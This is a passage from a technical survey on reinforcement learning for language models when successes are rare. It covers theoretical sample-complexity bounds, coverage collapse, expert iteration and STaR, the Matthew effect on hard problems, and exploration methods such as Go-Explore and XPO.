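If the best policy would give a certain answer half the time and the base model gives it once in 10,000 samples, the ratio for that answer is 5,000. C is roughly the number of samples a trainer must draw from the base model to see a high reward by chance. C can never exceed e^(R/β), where R is the maximum reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000, so training could raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to at most one in 45,000. A strong penalty can therefore keep a rare answer rare even after perfect training.

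Foster and colleagues proved that an algorithm must either have a sizeable fraction of all possible outputs judged or draw a number of samples at least proportional to C. (The bound stops growing once C passes limits that are exponential in 1/β and in the number of features that describe an output.) The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good output, to which the base model gives a low probability. The algorithm may sample from the base model or from any adjusted version of it. An adjustment makes the hidden output likely only if the adjustment points almost exactly towards that output, and with many features there are exponentially many directions to try. Sampling from the base model instead takes about C draws to produce the output.

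Clever exploration can still reduce the number of judgements needed. For some algorithms that add an exploration bonus to preference training, this number does not depend on C, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, for which the number of judgements is also independent of C and the number of outputs it must sample is known. It describes each output by d numerical features and assumes that differences in reward are a linear function of them.

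SpannerSampling first draws many pairs of outputs from the base model. It has a pair judged only if its two outputs differ in a way that the pairs already judged do not cover. The number of pairs judged this way has a limit that depends on d, however many samples the algorithm draws. The algorithm then fits a reward model to the judgements and draws more outputs from the base model. It keeps outputs with high predicted reward more often, but ignores predictions where it has too little data. It has the kept outputs judged, refits the reward model and repeats.

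The number of judgements grows with d² and does not depend on C, while the number of samples grows in proportion to C. The algorithm is therefore attractive when judgements are harder to obtain than samples, as when human experts do the judging. Even after training, the policy works by filtering the base model's outputs, and it needs up to about C samples for each answer.

Assuming a common conjecture in complexity theory, Foster and colleagues proved that an algorithm cannot be efficient in both judgements and computing time if it skips this extra filtering and draws every judged output directly from a policy of the standard form. The result covers any method that changes only the training objective. In the proof, the features encode a hard logic puzzle, and a policy produces informative outputs only if its weights nearly solve the puzzle.

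For long outputs, C can be extremely large. If the best policy is twice as likely as the base model to choose the right token at each of 100 steps, the ratio for the whole output is 2¹⁰⁰. The amount of sampling that another algorithm by Foster and colleagues needs depends on the ratio for a single token, which is 2 in this example, even though the reward depends only on the finished output. The algorithm restarts generation from partial outputs and requires the best policy's choice of each token to follow a simple formula based on fixed features, which is not true in general.

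### Prompts that the base model covers and prompts that it does not

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied how the amount of ordinary policy gradient training needed depends on the base model. In their setting, each prompt has exactly one correct output, which is N tokens long, with k choices for each token. The features are fixed, and some setting of the weights scores every correct next token higher than its alternatives by a margin of at least γ. The reward is 1 if the whole output is correct and 0 otherwise.

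On prompts where the base model produces the correct output with probability at least p, a version of policy gradient can bring the error down to ε with about

(1/p + 1/ε) / γ²

judgements, apart from logarithmic factors. The 1/p has a simple explanation. When failures earn zero and the algorithm subtracts no baseline, only a correct output changes the weights, and it changes them in the same direction as supervised training on that output would. Policy gradient training is then supervised learning that has to wait about 1/p attempts for each example. The researchers also proved that no other way of calculating the advantage improves on this in the worst case.

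If the base model does no better than random guessing on a prompt, its chance of producing the correct output is 1/k^N, where k is the number of choices for each token and N is the number of tokens. With 32 choices for each of 128 tokens, k^N is more than 10¹⁹². In this case, the base model gives the trainer no useful advantage, and the compute needed for training can grow exponentially with the length of the output.

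The number of judgements needed to reach a given overall error depends on what Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the *likelihood quantile*. For a target error of 5%, this is the 5th percentile, across prompts, of the probability that the base model gives to the correct output. Suppose the base model has at least a 1 in 100 chance of success on 95% of prompts and can only guess at random on the rest. If the target error is above 5%, the number of judgements needed for the search part of training is proportional to 100. Below 5%, it can rise to k^N. The researchers call this the base-model barrier.

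They proved that the barrier applies to every algorithm that uses the base model and outcome rewards, at least for the hardest combinations of task and features. More pretraining doesn't avoid the barrier efficiently in the worst case either, because any pretraining method would need so many worked examples to do better than chance on the hardest prompts that ordinary pretraining on those examples would already have reached about the target error.

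Process rewards can keep the number of guesses from growing exponentially with output length. If a checker confirms after each token whether the output is correct so far, the policy can find the correct tokens one at a time, with roughly k guesses for each. The search then takes about Nk guesses (4,096 in the example with 128 tokens) instead of k^N. This assumes that the checker is always right about partial outputs, which is hard to achieve in practice.

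In an experiment on synthetic sequences of that length, four of the 32 types of prompt started with a success probability below one in a trillion. Training with outcome rewards left all four near zero after about four million rollouts, while process rewards raised their average. A chance success was very unlikely at those odds, so the result mainly shows that learning from the other 28 types did not carry over to these four.

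The researchers also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on MATH-500, using 64 outputs per problem. The post-trained model did better overall, but both had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest problems. This is weaker evidence for a barrier, since 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%.

### Why pretraining loss can mispredict coverage

Developers usually judge pretraining by the cross-entropy loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the next token of real text, but a lower loss does not guarantee better coverage. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 prompts with one correct answer apiece. Model A gives every correct answer a probability of 1%. Model B gives 90 of them a probability of 90% and the other ten a probability of one in a billion. Model B has the lower average loss (2.2 against 4.6) and is far more likely to be right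 on a single attempt. With 500 attempts per prompt, though, Model A would solve about 99% of the prompts and Model B about 90%. Only Model A is a useful starting point for training on the ten prompts that Model B almost never solves.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, defined a measure that captures this difference. The *coverage profile* takes good outputs from some target distribution π and gives the share that the model π̂ makes at least N times less likely than the target does:

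Cov_N = probability, for y drawn from π, that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

In the example, the target always gives the correct answer. A lower coverage profile is better, and at N = 500 it is 0 for Model A and 10% for Model B. Chen and colleagues proved that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, which draws about N outputs and keeps the best. The profile measures how much of the target the model misses at each sampling budget, whereas the coverage coefficient describes only the worst output.

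Apart from a constant, the loss is the average logarithm of that ratio, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. If an answer never appears in the training data, a model that fits the data exactly may give it zero probability. The expected loss is then infinite, even if the answer is so rare that missing it hardly matters. Conversely, when the team trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the fit to the data distribution improved throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Choosing the checkpoint with the best fit gave a worse pass@N than choosing one with a method designed for coverage.

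Output length can also make the loss misleading. The loss for a whole output tends to grow with its length, so a standard formula for converting loss into coverage predicts that the number of samples needed will grow exponentially with length. But in the graph-reasoning experiments, coverage at the end of training did not depend on length. Chen and colleagues proved a bound that helps explain this result. For a model that maximises the likelihood of its training data, the share of poorly covered outputs shrinks as the number of training examples grows, with no direct dependence on length.

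The proof compares the model's log-likelihood on the training outputs with that of the true distribution. If the model makes an output at least N times less likely than the true distribution does, it loses at least log N on that output. It can gain only a limited amount on the others, so a model that covers many outputs badly cannot be the one that fits the data best. The bound assumes that the model can represent the true distribution. It also concerns coverage of the training data, which helps with a later task only if the data include good answers to that task.

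Trainers usually can't measure the profile itself, because it depends on the unknown true distribution. When choosing between checkpoints for feedback training, they can instead compare each checkpoint's pass@k on the target prompts, with k close to the number of rollouts the budget allows.

### How training can destroy good coverage

Good initial coverage can disappear during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured coverage as the average number of samples needed to see a best possible output. They studied REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, on constructed single-prompt tasks where the base model gives a best output at least one time in six. Training raises the average reward at every step, but the probability of a best output becomes exponentially small before it recovers. Training therefore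 takes exponentially many steps to nearly reach the maximum reward, while best-of-N sampling from the base model would find a best output in a handful of attempts.

This happens because REINFORCE changes an output's score in proportion to the output's current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Unlucky sampling cannot be the cause, because the proof uses exact gradients. Suppose the best output has reward 1 and probability 20%, a slightly worse one has reward 0.9 and probability 60%, and the remaining 20% is spread thinly over many worthless outputs. The average reward is 0.74. The best output's score rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052, and the slightly worse one's at 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. Because the slightly worse output's score rises faster, the probability of the best output falls at first, even though the average reward rises. Huang and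 colleagues proved that this effect becomes extreme in their tasks.

A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. A strong penalty keeps the policy from improving much, while one weak enough to allow near-optimal performance pulls the policy back only after most of the coverage is lost.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference policy. The trainer applies a strong penalty, improves the policy a little, makes the improved policy the new reference, and repeats. With exact optimisation, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^(ηr) and rescales the total to one, where r is the reward and η sets the size of the step. The multiplier depends only on the reward, so the best output becomes more likely relative to every other output, however rare it is. In the example with η = 1, the probability of the best output rises from 20% to 24.5%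 in one round instead of falling.

Optimisation is inexact in practice, but Huang and colleagues proved that if each round comes close enough to its target, then on most prompts the policy's chance of producing a best output never falls below half the base model's. They obtained guarantees of this kind for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets. The number of samples needed still grows in proportion to the base model's coverage coefficient, so resets preserve rare successes but do not make them easier to find.

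The danger is greatest with graded rewards. With a pass/fail reward and a single prompt, the average reward is the success rate, so exact training cannot raise the average while lowering the success rate. With many prompts, the average can rise while the success rate on some of them falls, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Several developers already use resets, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Huang and colleagues demonstrated the collapse and its remedy on a small artificial task, so it is unclear how often coverage collapses this way when developers train language models.

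### When a wrong method earns more reward

A model can learn the wrong thing even from frequent successes. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) studied problems that a model solves in several steps, choosing one of a fixed set of operations at each step. A checker evaluates only the final answer. The model can already perform every operation and has to learn when to use each one.

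They proved that training makes a model more likely to choose a given operation at a given step if what they call the *task-advantage ratio* is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1. This ratio is the probability of a correct final answer when the model chooses that operation, divided by the probability when it chooses anything else at that step.

The ratio depends on how well the model handles the rest of the problem. Suppose the right method for the first step leads to a correct answer only if the model also gets the second step right, which it does 10% of the time, while a crude shortcut gives the correct answer 30% of the time. The ratio for the right method is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, so training initially suppresses it, even though it would always work if the model mastered the second step. If the model got the second step right half the time, the ratio would be about 1.7, and training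 would favour the right method from the start.

Barzilai and colleagues proved that with a poor base model, training can settle permanently on a wrong combination of steps. When the correct choices have a clear advantage throughout, training finds the right combination, and the number of updates grows only with the square of the number of steps. The number of updates doesn't reflect the extra sampling needed when successes are rare, because the algorithm keeps sampling until it has a correct answer for each prompt. A trainer should therefore look at how the model reaches its rare successes as well as how many there are. If most of them come from a shortcut, more of the same training may strengthen it.

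### What the proofs leave possible

Most of these proofs assume a model with fixed features, where training adjusts only a final layer of weights. Developers normally train many layers at once, which changes the features. This difference matters more for the favourable results than for the lower bounds. The lower bounds still rule out an algorithm that works efficiently for every model and task, because such an algorithm would have to work for these simple models too. But a guarantee for SpannerSampling or for reference resets in a simple model does not automatically extend to a large language model.

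The lower bounds are also worst cases. In the proof by Foster and colleagues, there is no information about where the hidden output is, and the algorithm's failures do not help it search. The lower bound by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu grows with 1/γ², which is roughly the number of prompts that one can construct so that solving one does not help with the others. Real problems share methods, and these theorems neither rule out nor predict the transfer behind DAPO's gains on AIME, because they do not measure how much learning to solve one real problem improves a model on another.

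The proofs also limit the trainer, who can sample from the model but, in the lower bounds, learns only whether or how well a finished output succeeded. These bounds do not account for the extra information available to a trainer who supplies demonstrations, gives easier tasks first or obtains reliable judgements of partial work.

If none of that is available, whether rare successes are enough depends on whether the trainer has the resources to make about 1/p attempts for each success. With short answers and an accurate automatic checker, 10,000 attempts may be reasonable. If each attempt takes an AI agent several hours, even 100 may be too many.

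## Sampling more and training on the successes

If successes are rare but obtainable, a trainer can draw more samples, keep the ones that succeed and train the model on them. *Expert iteration* does this in a loop:

1. For each prompt, draw n rollouts from the current policy, or run a search that finds better outputs than the policy would produce on its own.
2. Run the checker and discard everything it rejects.
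3. Train the model on what remains, by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
4. Go back to the first step with the trained model.

The yield of the first round depends on pass@n. With 64 samples, a prompt with a 1% success rate produces at least one success 47% of the time, but one with a 0.01% rate does so only 0.64% of the time.

| Success rate p | Chance of at least one success in 64 samples | Samples for an even chance of one success |
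|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 47% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.64% | 6,932 |

Later rounds can solve prompts that the first round missed, because training on some prompts changes how the model handles others. If the first round raises the success rate on a related prompt from 0.01% to 1%, the second round is 74 times as likely as the first to solve it. If training on some prompts doesn't help with others, the trainer has to keep sampling each prompt until the model succeeds on it.

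### The link to the policy gradient

Let r(y) be 1 if the checker accepts rollout y and 0 if it rejects it. The success rate p is then the expected reward, and its gradient is

∇p = average over rollouts of r(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Only successes contribute to this average. As Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *STaR*, one small fine-tuning step on fresh successes is therefore a policy gradient step without a baseline. Expert iteration usually takes many steps before it samples again, so most of its updates use outputs from a slightly outdated policy. Unlike GRPO, it also ignores failures, but neither method learns from a prompt with no successes.

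*Beyond Human Data* (2023) derives the same loop from expectation-maximization, a statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables, and calls it ReST-EM. The aim is to maximize log p, averaged over prompts. In the expectation step, the trainer samples from the policy and discards the failures, which gives the distribution of outputs conditional on being correct, π(y | x) r(y) / p. In the maximization step, the trainer makes those outputs more likely. If both steps were exact, the average of log p could not fall. In practice, ReST-EM brought significant gains in mathematics and programming without harming other abilities. However, it could overfit, and the trained model's accuracy still fell short of what repeated sampling could reach.

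The two derivations weight prompts differently. Suppose a trainer draws 64 samples for each of 1,000 prompts, and the model's success rate is 50% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the other half. The easy prompts will produce about 16,000 successes and the hard ones about 32, so 99.8% of the training data will come from prompts on which the model needed little help. Keeping one success per solved prompt leaves about 500 easy examples and 31 hard ones. More generally, averaging over the successes for each prompt multiplies that prompt's policy gradient by (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p. With 64 samples, this is 2 for the easy prompts and 62 for the hard ones.

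*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives harder prompts more weight with its algorithm, MaxRL. In experiments with mazes and with a small language model on school mathematics, MaxRL found at least one correct rollout for a larger share of prompts than GRPO did, and the gap persisted as training continued. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) amplifies the advantages on hard prompts. On AIME benchmarks, the method's accuracy was higher than the best competing method's by up to 5 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and up to 6.25 points with an 8-billion-parameter model. Both methods make better use of rare successes, but the policy still has to sample them.

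### Search as a source of better outputs

Expert iteration began with board games, where a program can find much better moves by searching than by sampling from its policy. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it for Hex. The "expert" was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations from a position and concentrates on the moves that have done well so far. The "apprentice" was a neural network trained to predict the moves the search chose. The trained network then guided the next search towards promising moves, which made the expert stronger and gave the apprentice better moves to imitate.

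After training on several batches of 100,000 positions, the network matched the search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. A search guided by the network won 97% of games against the unguided search, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The network was about 50 Elo points stronger when it was trained on how the search had divided its simulations among all the moves, instead of only on the move the search chose. That difference corresponds to winning roughly 57% of games against the other version.

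Anthony and colleagues then compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, starting both from the same network. Expert iteration learned stronger policies faster and varied little between runs. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59% when MoHex used 100,000. MoHex 2.0 was already considerably stronger than MoHex 1.0. DeepMind independently developed AlphaGo Zero, which applied the same idea to Go with about 100,000 times as much training computation. Its successor, AlphaZero, extended the idea to chess and shogi.

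These games avoid the problem of having no successes to train on. Every game of Hex has a winner, so a program that plays against itself always has winning moves to learn from, however badly it plays. The program can also simulate the result of any move exactly. A language model isn't guaranteed to produce any successes, and judging a half-finished proof or piece of code is much harder than following the rules of Hex.

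Most expert iteration with language models therefore uses plain sampling plus a checker as the expert. According to Anthony and colleagues, the gap between expert and apprentice limits how much the apprentice can learn in a round. The apprentice's success rate is p, and with an accurate checker the expert's is pass@n. When p is practically zero, the apprentice can learn almost nothing from the expert.

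### Showing the model the answer

Zelikman and colleagues ran into this limit with their Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, about ten worked examples and prompted it to write out its reasoning before answering. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the fine-tuned model for the next round. Eventually, the model stopped solving new problems.

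They also added *rationalization*. For each question the model got wrong, they put the correct answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt before training, as if the model had produced the reasoning without help.

| Method | CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
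| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR with rationalization came close to the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and fine-tuned on the answers. Rationalization helped more with addition. A single round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from below 1% to 32%, and the model could learn sums of several lengths at once. Without rationalization, it generally did badly on sums of one length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. On GSM8K, rationalization supplied solutions for only 0.5% of the training questions, so GPT-J rarely found a way to reach the answer even when given it.

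Rationalization weakens the filter, because a model that has seen the answer can repeat it after any reasoning. Ordinary sampling can also reward bad reasoning, because random guessing is right about 20% of the time on CommonsenseQA's five-choice questions. Zelikman and colleagues tried drawing more samples at a higher temperature instead of using rationalization, and consistently got worse models than with STaR alone. More of the accepted answers followed incorrect reasoning, and in the addition task, the written working became nonsense. Drawing more samples can therefore do harm when the check covers only the final answer.

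GPT-J is long obsolete, and leading models now solve nearly all of GSM8K. Reinforcement learning with continual updates, as in GRPO, has taken over much of STaR's role, but trainers still use forms of rationalization. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026), the model revises its own failed attempt with the reference answer in view. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model solved only 0.03% of clock-reading prompts, but the checker accepted its revisions on 57% of the failures. On jigsaw puzzles, it solved 0.21% unaided and successfully revised 92% of the failures. Clock-reading accuracy stayed at zero throughout reinforcement learning from the same starting point with eight rollouts per prompt. Revision produces far more training examples than unaided sampling, but the acceptance rates do not measure how well the trained model reads clocks without help.

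*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) added hints to GRPO and found that abstract, high-level hints worked best, while revealing the correct answer hurt performance. The hints helped most after ordinary GRPO had stopped improving, and they raised pass@1024, which GRPO alone left unchanged. An abstract hint leaves the model to work out the steps, so a correct answer is better evidence that the reasoning was useful.

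### Formal proofs and problems of graded difficulty

Lucky answers are much less of a problem in formal mathematics, where a program called a proof assistant checks every step. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) applied expert iteration to Lean, a proof assistant. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-f, searched for proofs of a fixed set of statements, trained on the proofs it found, and searched again. The trainers had to supply the statements but not their proofs.

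Alternating between search and training solved more statements than search alone for the same total compute, because training on the proofs already found improves later searches. Alternating works best when some statements are only slightly beyond what the model can already prove. The researchers wrote a generator that produced inequalities of varying difficulty, and the model solved progressively harder ones through expert iteration. They also collected competition-style statements by hand and used them to achieve the best results at the time on miniF2F, a benchmark with 244 validation and 244 test problems.

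Zelikman and colleagues noted that, besides the loop, this success relied on an exact checker, many samples per problem, a separately trained network to guide the search, and a model already trained on a large amount of mathematics. Later provers have far surpassed the 2022 results and mostly work from larger sets of statements. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) ran expert iteration on statements that language models had translated from ordinary mathematical text into Lean, adding more over successive rounds. A valid proof of a mistranslated statement does not solve the original problem, so translation brings back a form of false acceptance. The developers therefore had a language model judge whether each translation was faithful and complete. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also generated variants of the problem it was trying to solve.

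### Most of the gains go to easier problems

An average score can hide how little training helps with the hardest problems. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, examined a mathematics training run of Olmo 3.1, an open model, using the 30 questions of AIME 2025 for evaluation. Noukhovitch labelled a question "hard" if the initial model failed all 32 attempts at it, and divided the rest evenly into "medium" and "easy". The initial model's average success rate was 0% on hard questions, 3.8% on medium ones and 22.7% on easy ones.

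The easy questions improved greatly and accounted for most of the rise in the overall score. At the end, most of the hard questions still had no success in 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the *Matthew effect*, after the biblical line that those who have will be given more. A question with a true success rate of several per cent could still fail 32 times in a row. This makes the result more striking, because if some of the hard questions had only been unlucky in the first measurement, they should have done better in the second even without training.

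*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found the same pattern in the training problems. If the model had solved a problem one to six times in eight attempts, its success rate had risen by 16 to 18 percentage points when the problem next came up. At the two ends of the range, the gains were only 5 and 2 points. This roughly follows p(1 − p), the rate at which the success rate changes with the model's scores. The base model solved only 24% of the hard training problems within 64 samples, but 44% with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, so many failures had come from running out of tokens.

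The habit of finishing within the token limit accounted for much of what spread between problems. Early in training, finishing within the limit explained 48% of the variation in reward within groups. The knowledge needed for a particular problem did not detectably spread. Once the policy sampled a success on a hard problem, training made it reliable on that problem but not on others, so getting a first success remained the bottleneck on new problems. This would explain the Matthew effect, because a model that already solves a question some of the time gains from better habits, while a model that lacks the method gains almost nothing.

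*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports more transfer. When a model trained only on hard problems, its pass@128 rose steadily on problems the base model could not solve, which did not happen with GRPO on the full dataset. But the model trained on hard problems gradually forgot easier ones, and these losses could hide the gains in an overall score. Trainers who try this should therefore report results by how difficult the problems were for the base model, and probably keep some easy problems in the mixture.

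Progress on a hard problem also tends to be abrupt. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes prompts on which the model only failed for many steps and then quickly began to succeed. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), such transitions could take hundreds or thousands of training steps on a single programming problem. In a large, mixed dataset, any one hard problem comes up too rarely for the model to get that much practice on it.

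### Spending more rollouts on the hard prompts

To counter the Matthew effect, Noukhovitch proposes *Never Give Up*, which concentrates on the hard problems, and applies it to both mathematics and code. Sampling until the model succeeds takes many rollouts on such problems, about 1/p for each success if the success rate is p. If the model cannot solve a prompt at all, the sampling never ends, so the trainer has to set a limit. With a limit of 1,000 rollouts, the model would solve about 10% of the prompts on which its success rate is 0.01%, and the trainer would spend the full 1,000 on each of the others.

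Persistent sampling also causes trouble in asynchronous training, where some processors generate rollouts while others update the weights. The policy may change many times while the system is still sampling a hard prompt, so an eventual success may come from an outdated version of the model. The trainer can correct for the difference or discard the oldest samples, but correcting adds noise and discarding wastes rollouts that took a lot of compute to collect.

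One success is rarely enough to start learning. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games, then used outcome rewards to teach them when to switch strategy. The expected number of successful groups best predicted whether a run would start learning, and an expected number of about 35 gave a run a 50% chance. The models never learned one switch with the normal training budget, but with four to eight times as much training, they learned it as often as this measure predicted.

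If the same threshold held elsewhere, a prompt type with a success rate of 1% would need about 74 groups of 64 rollouts, or 4,700 rollouts. At 0.01%, it would need about 5,500 groups, or 350,000 rollouts. The threshold of 35 comes from tiny models in an artificial environment and will surely differ for large ones. Still, estimating how many successful groups the planned rollouts are likely to produce is a quick check before launching a run.

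A trainer can also increase the number of rollouts for every prompt, not just the hard ones. *BroRL* (2025) used 512 rollouts for each of 128 prompts, or 65,536 per training step. With 512 rollouts, a prompt with a 0.1% success rate has a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and a prompt with a 0.01% success rate has a 5% chance. *BroRL* compared this approach with continuing the prolonged training method introduced in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). Training with 512 rollouts per prompt raised the average programming score by 1.48 points, compared with 0.74 for continued ProRL training, and used a similar total number of samples and fewer GPU hours.

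Larger groups do not reduce the number of samples needed per success, so their advantage must come from something else. Raising the probability of some outputs lowers that of others, because probabilities sum to one. The outputs that become less likely can include correct answers that were not sampled, and a larger group misses fewer of these. However, the gains in *BroRL* were modest, and they are averages over whole benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about problems where the success rate started near zero.

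Extra rollouts may also help little even when some succeed, as with the prompts that Chen and colleagues called "unlearnable". After training on a rare success, a trainer should check that the success rate on that prompt has risen before sampling many more rollouts.

### Losing correct methods along the way

Training on successes can narrow the range of methods a model uses, because a finite set of samples may miss rare ones. With unlimited samples, filtering would remove the failures and leave the relative frequencies of the correct outputs unchanged. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 10% of the time and by an unusual one 0.5% of the time. In 64 samples, the unusual method has only a 27% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, training on the common method makes the unusual one rarer, and the next round is less likely to find it. This matters if the unusual method is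 the only one that works on a harder problem.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found such narrowing in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training mostly reinforced correct solutions to problems the base model was already likely to solve, and suppressed correct solutions that were initially unlikely. Learning to solve some training problems also made correct solutions to others less likely, which lowered pass@k.

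Filtering can reduce variety even when the training data come from a stronger model. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a developer's account of the Olmo 3 work, reports that removing programs that failed their tests often hurt models trained on long written reasoning. One explanation the developer gives is that the filter removes the harder problems, because those have the most failures. The developer did not see this effect in data that gave the answer directly.

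The number of accepted rollouts is a poor measure of progress in expert iteration, because it can keep rising while the model only becomes more reliable on easy prompts. Two more informative measures are the number of prompts the model solves for the first time in each round and pass@k at a large k, tracked separately for each level of starting difficulty. If first-time solutions nearly stop while single-attempt accuracy keeps improving, another round of the same sampling will mostly produce more examples of what the model already does.

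## Making the model try more varied outputs

GRPO and expert iteration sample outputs from the current policy and rely on good ones appearing by chance. Researchers call this *passive exploration* because nothing in the procedure favours outputs that the policy has not tried. *Active exploration* makes the feedback more informative by changing what the trainer samples or which samples go to the judge. For example, a trainer might add a bonus to the reward for novel outputs, or request judgements only on outputs whose quality is uncertain.

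Some methods for making outputs more varied help a model find its first success on a zero-reward prompt. Others only keep training from narrowing the model's outputs on prompts it already solves some of the time, which is useful but doesn't help with zero-reward prompts.

### Novelty bonuses in video games

Much of the work on active exploration grew out of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves through deadly rooms collecting keys and treasure. Even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Tree search, which worked well for Hex and Go, scores zero. *Go-Explore* (2019) attributes this to the game having too many possible states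 to search.

*Count-based* methods add a bonus to the game's own reward, such as

bonus = 1 / √n(s)

where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Exact counts are useless when the state is a screen image, because the agent sees most images only once. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with *pseudo-counts*, which come from a model of how likely each screen is given the screens so far. A new screen that resembles old ones then counts as partly familiar. Their agent explored 15 rooms.

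*Random network distillation* is a simpler way to measure familiarity. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks with experience. Even an agent that maximised only this bonus, not the game's score, found more than half of the rooms.

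A novelty bonus based on the error in predicting the next screen can also keep an agent in front of anything random, which researchers call the "noisy TV" problem. One of Burda and colleagues' comparison agents kept moving back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated its last action at random, so it could never predict which side of the boundary it would end up on. Random network distillation avoids this problem because the numbers the agent has to predict contain no randomness. Agents trained with it still struggled with long-range plans. To finish the first level, they had to save two keys for the last doors and give up the reward for opening nearer ones, which they rarely did.

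### Returning to a promising state before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blamed two faults for the remaining failures. Agents lost track of promising places that they had already reached, and their random exploratory moves kept them from getting back there. Their Go-Explore method separates returning from exploring:

1. Keep an archive of the states reached so far, with similar screens grouped into one "cell", and store the best known sequence of actions leading to each cell.
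2. Pick a cell, with a preference for promising ones.
3. Return to it directly by restoring the simulator's saved state.
4. Explore from there with random actions, add any new cells to the archive, and repeat.

The stored sequences are brittle, so a second phase uses them as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with randomness.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge, mean score | Pitfall, mean score |
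|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 0 |
| Pseudo-counts | 3,700 | – |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with game-specific cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |

When the cells recorded game-specific details such as the agent's room and position, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge exceeded the human record of 1.2 million.

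Go-Explore also solved a simulated robotics task that gave a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus also found none, though it used the same cells as Go-Explore and had 50 times as much experience. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

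The return step is easy with language models because a trainer can restart generation from any partial text, but defining a useful cell is much harder. A new room in a game is often progress, whereas almost every long text is new, even if it only rewords an earlier mistake. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) adds that random changes to individual tokens mostly produce incoherent text. Outputs need to vary in their ideas or strategies.

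### Optimism in training on comparisons

RLHF normally explores passively too. A common version uses *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats

β × log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x))

as the policy's implied reward for output y, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Training makes the implied reward of the preferred output higher than that of the rejected one. In the online version, the trainer keeps sampling new pairs from the updated policy.

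*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that online DPO can fail even when there are only two possible outputs. If the base model gives the better output a small enough probability, online DPO has a fixed chance of still missing it after ½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005.

Their alternative, XPO, changes the training objective by one term:

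1. Draw one output from the current policy and one from the base model, and have a judge compare them.
2. Calculate the DPO loss on all comparisons so far.
3. Add α × Σ log π(ỹ), where the sum runs over the outputs ỹ drawn from the base model and α sets the strength of exploration.
4. Choose the policy that minimises the total, and repeat.

Minimising the added term makes the policy less likely to produce outputs that the base model readily produces, and more likely to produce others. The DPO loss keeps the policy consistent with the comparisons already made.

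The term is a form of optimism, as the equation for the best policy π* shows:

β × log(π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) = r(x, y) − V*(x)

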